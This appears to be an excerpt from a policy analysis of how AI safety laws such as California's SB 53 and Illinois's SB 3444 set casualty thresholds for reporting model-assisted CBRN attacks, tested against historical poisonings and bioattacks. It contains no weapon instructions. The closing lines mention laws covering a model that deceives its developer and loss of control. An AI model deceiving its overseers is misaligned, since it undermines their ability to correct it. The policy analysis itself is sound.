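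The filters change which historical attacks are relevant. The table is based on the assumption that the attackers had asked a model for help with the kind of work their attack required.

| Case | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Expert-level help | Help not publicly available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonestown | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Nanjing poisoning | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
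| Tokyo sarin attack | Probably | Plausible | Plausible |
| Rajneeshee poisoning | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Anthrax letters | No | Plausible | Plausible |
| Aum's biological attacks | No | Plausible | Plausible |

Jonestown and Nanjing killed the most people among the private cases, but the perpetrators used well-known poisons that required little expertise. Expert help was more relevant to the anthrax letters and Aum's biological attacks, which caused too few casualties to meet the threshold. Of these six, only the Tokyo attack probably passes every test. Lowering the casualty figure would not bring in every attack that now falls short, because some would still fail the other tests.

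"Expert-level" could refer to the quality of the help or to the user's need for it, though the wording suggests quality. If the Justice Department was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was already an expert, and a model could have given him expert-level advice without telling him anything new. The attack would then probably be excluded because the model made no material contribution, not because its help fell short of expert level.

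### When crossing the threshold protects the developer

A developer benefits under SB 53 if an attack stays below the threshold, but could have benefited under the other Illinois bill, SB 3444, if an attack reached that bill's threshold. In the version that the Illinois General Assembly received in February 2026, the casualty threshold for the liability shield was 100 people dead or seriously injured.

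The shield could produce odd results in a case like the Tokyo attack, which killed or severely injured about 66 people on the most common figures. If a model had helped Aum, those victims could have sued the developer under ordinary law. But if a court had also classed 34 of the moderately injured as seriously injured, the total would have reached 100 and the shield could have applied. The developer would then have wanted a broad definition of serious injury and the victims a narrow one, the reverse of their likely positions under SB 53.

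SB 3444 also lacked the words "single incident". A developer whose model had helped with four attacks, each with 25 victims, could have argued that the casualties should be added together, which would have given it protection it did not have after the first attack. A court might have rejected this argument, but the text did not clearly prevent it.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically require intent or recklessness, although the bill would have required one or the other. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". A month later, OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons,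 according to Miller (2026), in *It’s just a bill*. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which became law. The shield did not become law, but it illustrates that a lower threshold is stricter on developers only if crossing it adds to their duties.

### Five ways to change the trigger

Critics who accept the argument from past attacks could propose several remedies. The table shows how each would treat five cases, assuming that a model gave expert-level help that contributed materially and that its developer knew.

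| Trigger | Tokyo | Anthrax letters | Rajneeshee poisoning | Aum's biological attacks | Litvinenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Probably | No | Probably not | No | No |
| More than 10 dead or seriously injured | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| More than 50 dead or admitted to a hospital | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Any use or attempted use of a CBRN weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
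| Near misses as well as harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One death or one serious injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Lowering the threshold to more than 10 people would narrowly capture the anthrax letters, because 11 people had inhalation anthrax. The Rajneeshee poisoning would cross it only if at least 11 people were seriously injured, about a quarter of the number admitted to hospitals. No number above zero would capture an attempt that hurt nobody. A lower number would also widen the act's other two routes, loss of control and autonomous crime, unless lawmakers set a separate figure for weapons. Past poisonings provide no evidence about those two routes.

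**Defining serious injury** would add few reports and settle many disputes, but the choice of definition could change whether the Tokyo attack meets the threshold. Counting hospital admissions would put the attack far above 50, while requiring immediate danger to life could put it below. Lawmakers could start from definitions in criminal law, but would need to adapt them to diseases and radiation injuries that develop slowly. No definition of injury would settle whether the anthrax letters meet the threshold, because that depends more on what counts as property damage.

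**An AI law could cover any use of a CBRN weapon**, as federal criminal law already does. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020) makes it a crime to use such a weapon, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one, with no minimum number of victims. A death only increases the possible punishment. But copying the federal definition would be a mistake. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2332a* shows that it also covers ordinary "destructive devices," and OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 2332A* lists the prosecution of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, as the leading case. An AI law would need to leave out conventional bombs and probably bare threats, since a hoax requires no expert help.

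Once limited in this way, the trigger would produce few reports. START's database lists 284 attacks and attempted attacks by private groups and individuals over 35 years, or about eight a year worldwide. Regulators could have handled that number even if AI had helped with every one. The main difficulty would be deciding what counts as a weapon, because without the high casualty threshold, a poisoned drink or a minor chemical burn could qualify.

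New York's original RAISE Act came closest to covering near misses. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the act required a report within 72 hours of any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. Such a rule could have covered Aum's failed attempts or the alleged ricin plot in India, and would give regulators information before anyone died.

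It would also produce the most false alarms, because dangerous questions are much more common than attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10 million of a model's billion users is planning an attack. A monitoring system catches 90 percent of those 100 people but also wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else. The developer would report 90 real plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one report in 100 would be correct. Many of the innocent people might be scientists doing legitimate work. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report developers submit, and many weak reports could delay its response to a serious one. Because the duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, a broad rule might also discourage companies from looking closely.

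**One death or serious injury.** The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident to include one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or to serious harm to a person's health. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. This standard would cover the murder of Litvinenko but not the attempts at Kameido, where nobody is known to have become seriously ill. It is burdensome because it can apply to deaths unrelated to weapons, such as one that follows bad medical advice from a chatbot, and because people could dispute how much the AI contributed when the link is indirect. A version limited to CBRN weapons would be far less burdensome, since Binder's figures include 65 attacks in which the weapon's material is known to have killed someone, fewer than two a year.

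### The case for keeping fifty

The best argument for keeping the threshold at 50 deaths is that changing it would make little difference to how developers assess risk in advance. A developer can mainly judge what its model is capable of, because it does not know which users will attempt an attack or how many people each would hurt. If the model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the potential deaths would probably exceed both 10 and 50. Lowering the threshold would not make a model without that ability more dangerous.

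A high threshold also directs attention to the large attacks that cause most of the casualties. Because the record is heavy-tailed, a developer that spent most of its effort on small poisonings could neglect the rare attack that hurts more people than all of them together. The long-shot plot has five times the average toll of the certain one, and a threshold that treated both as catastrophes might hide that difference.

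Consistency between states also has practical value. California, New York and Illinois enacted the same figure in just over nine months, ending with the Illinois signing on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). If one state lowered its figure, developers would have to write assessments against two definitions, although they might just use the stricter one everywhere.

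These arguments are much weaker for incident reports. After an attack, the developer no longer has to estimate how many people might be hurt, and a report about 22 anthrax infections would help investigators whether or not the total later reached 51. The 24-hour warning is most useful while few people have been hurt.

Lawmakers could therefore keep the fifty-death threshold for advance assessments and require a report whenever expert-level help with a CBRN weapon contributes to any death or bodily injury. The act already uses that standard for stolen weights and loss of control. START's database contains at least 159 attacks that injured someone, or between four and five a year worldwide, so the added burden should be small even if ordinary crimes are included. The rule would still not cover Aum's biological attacks, which injured nobody. To include them, lawmakers would have to cover serious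 attempts too, much as the act already covers a model that deceives its developer before anyone is hurt.
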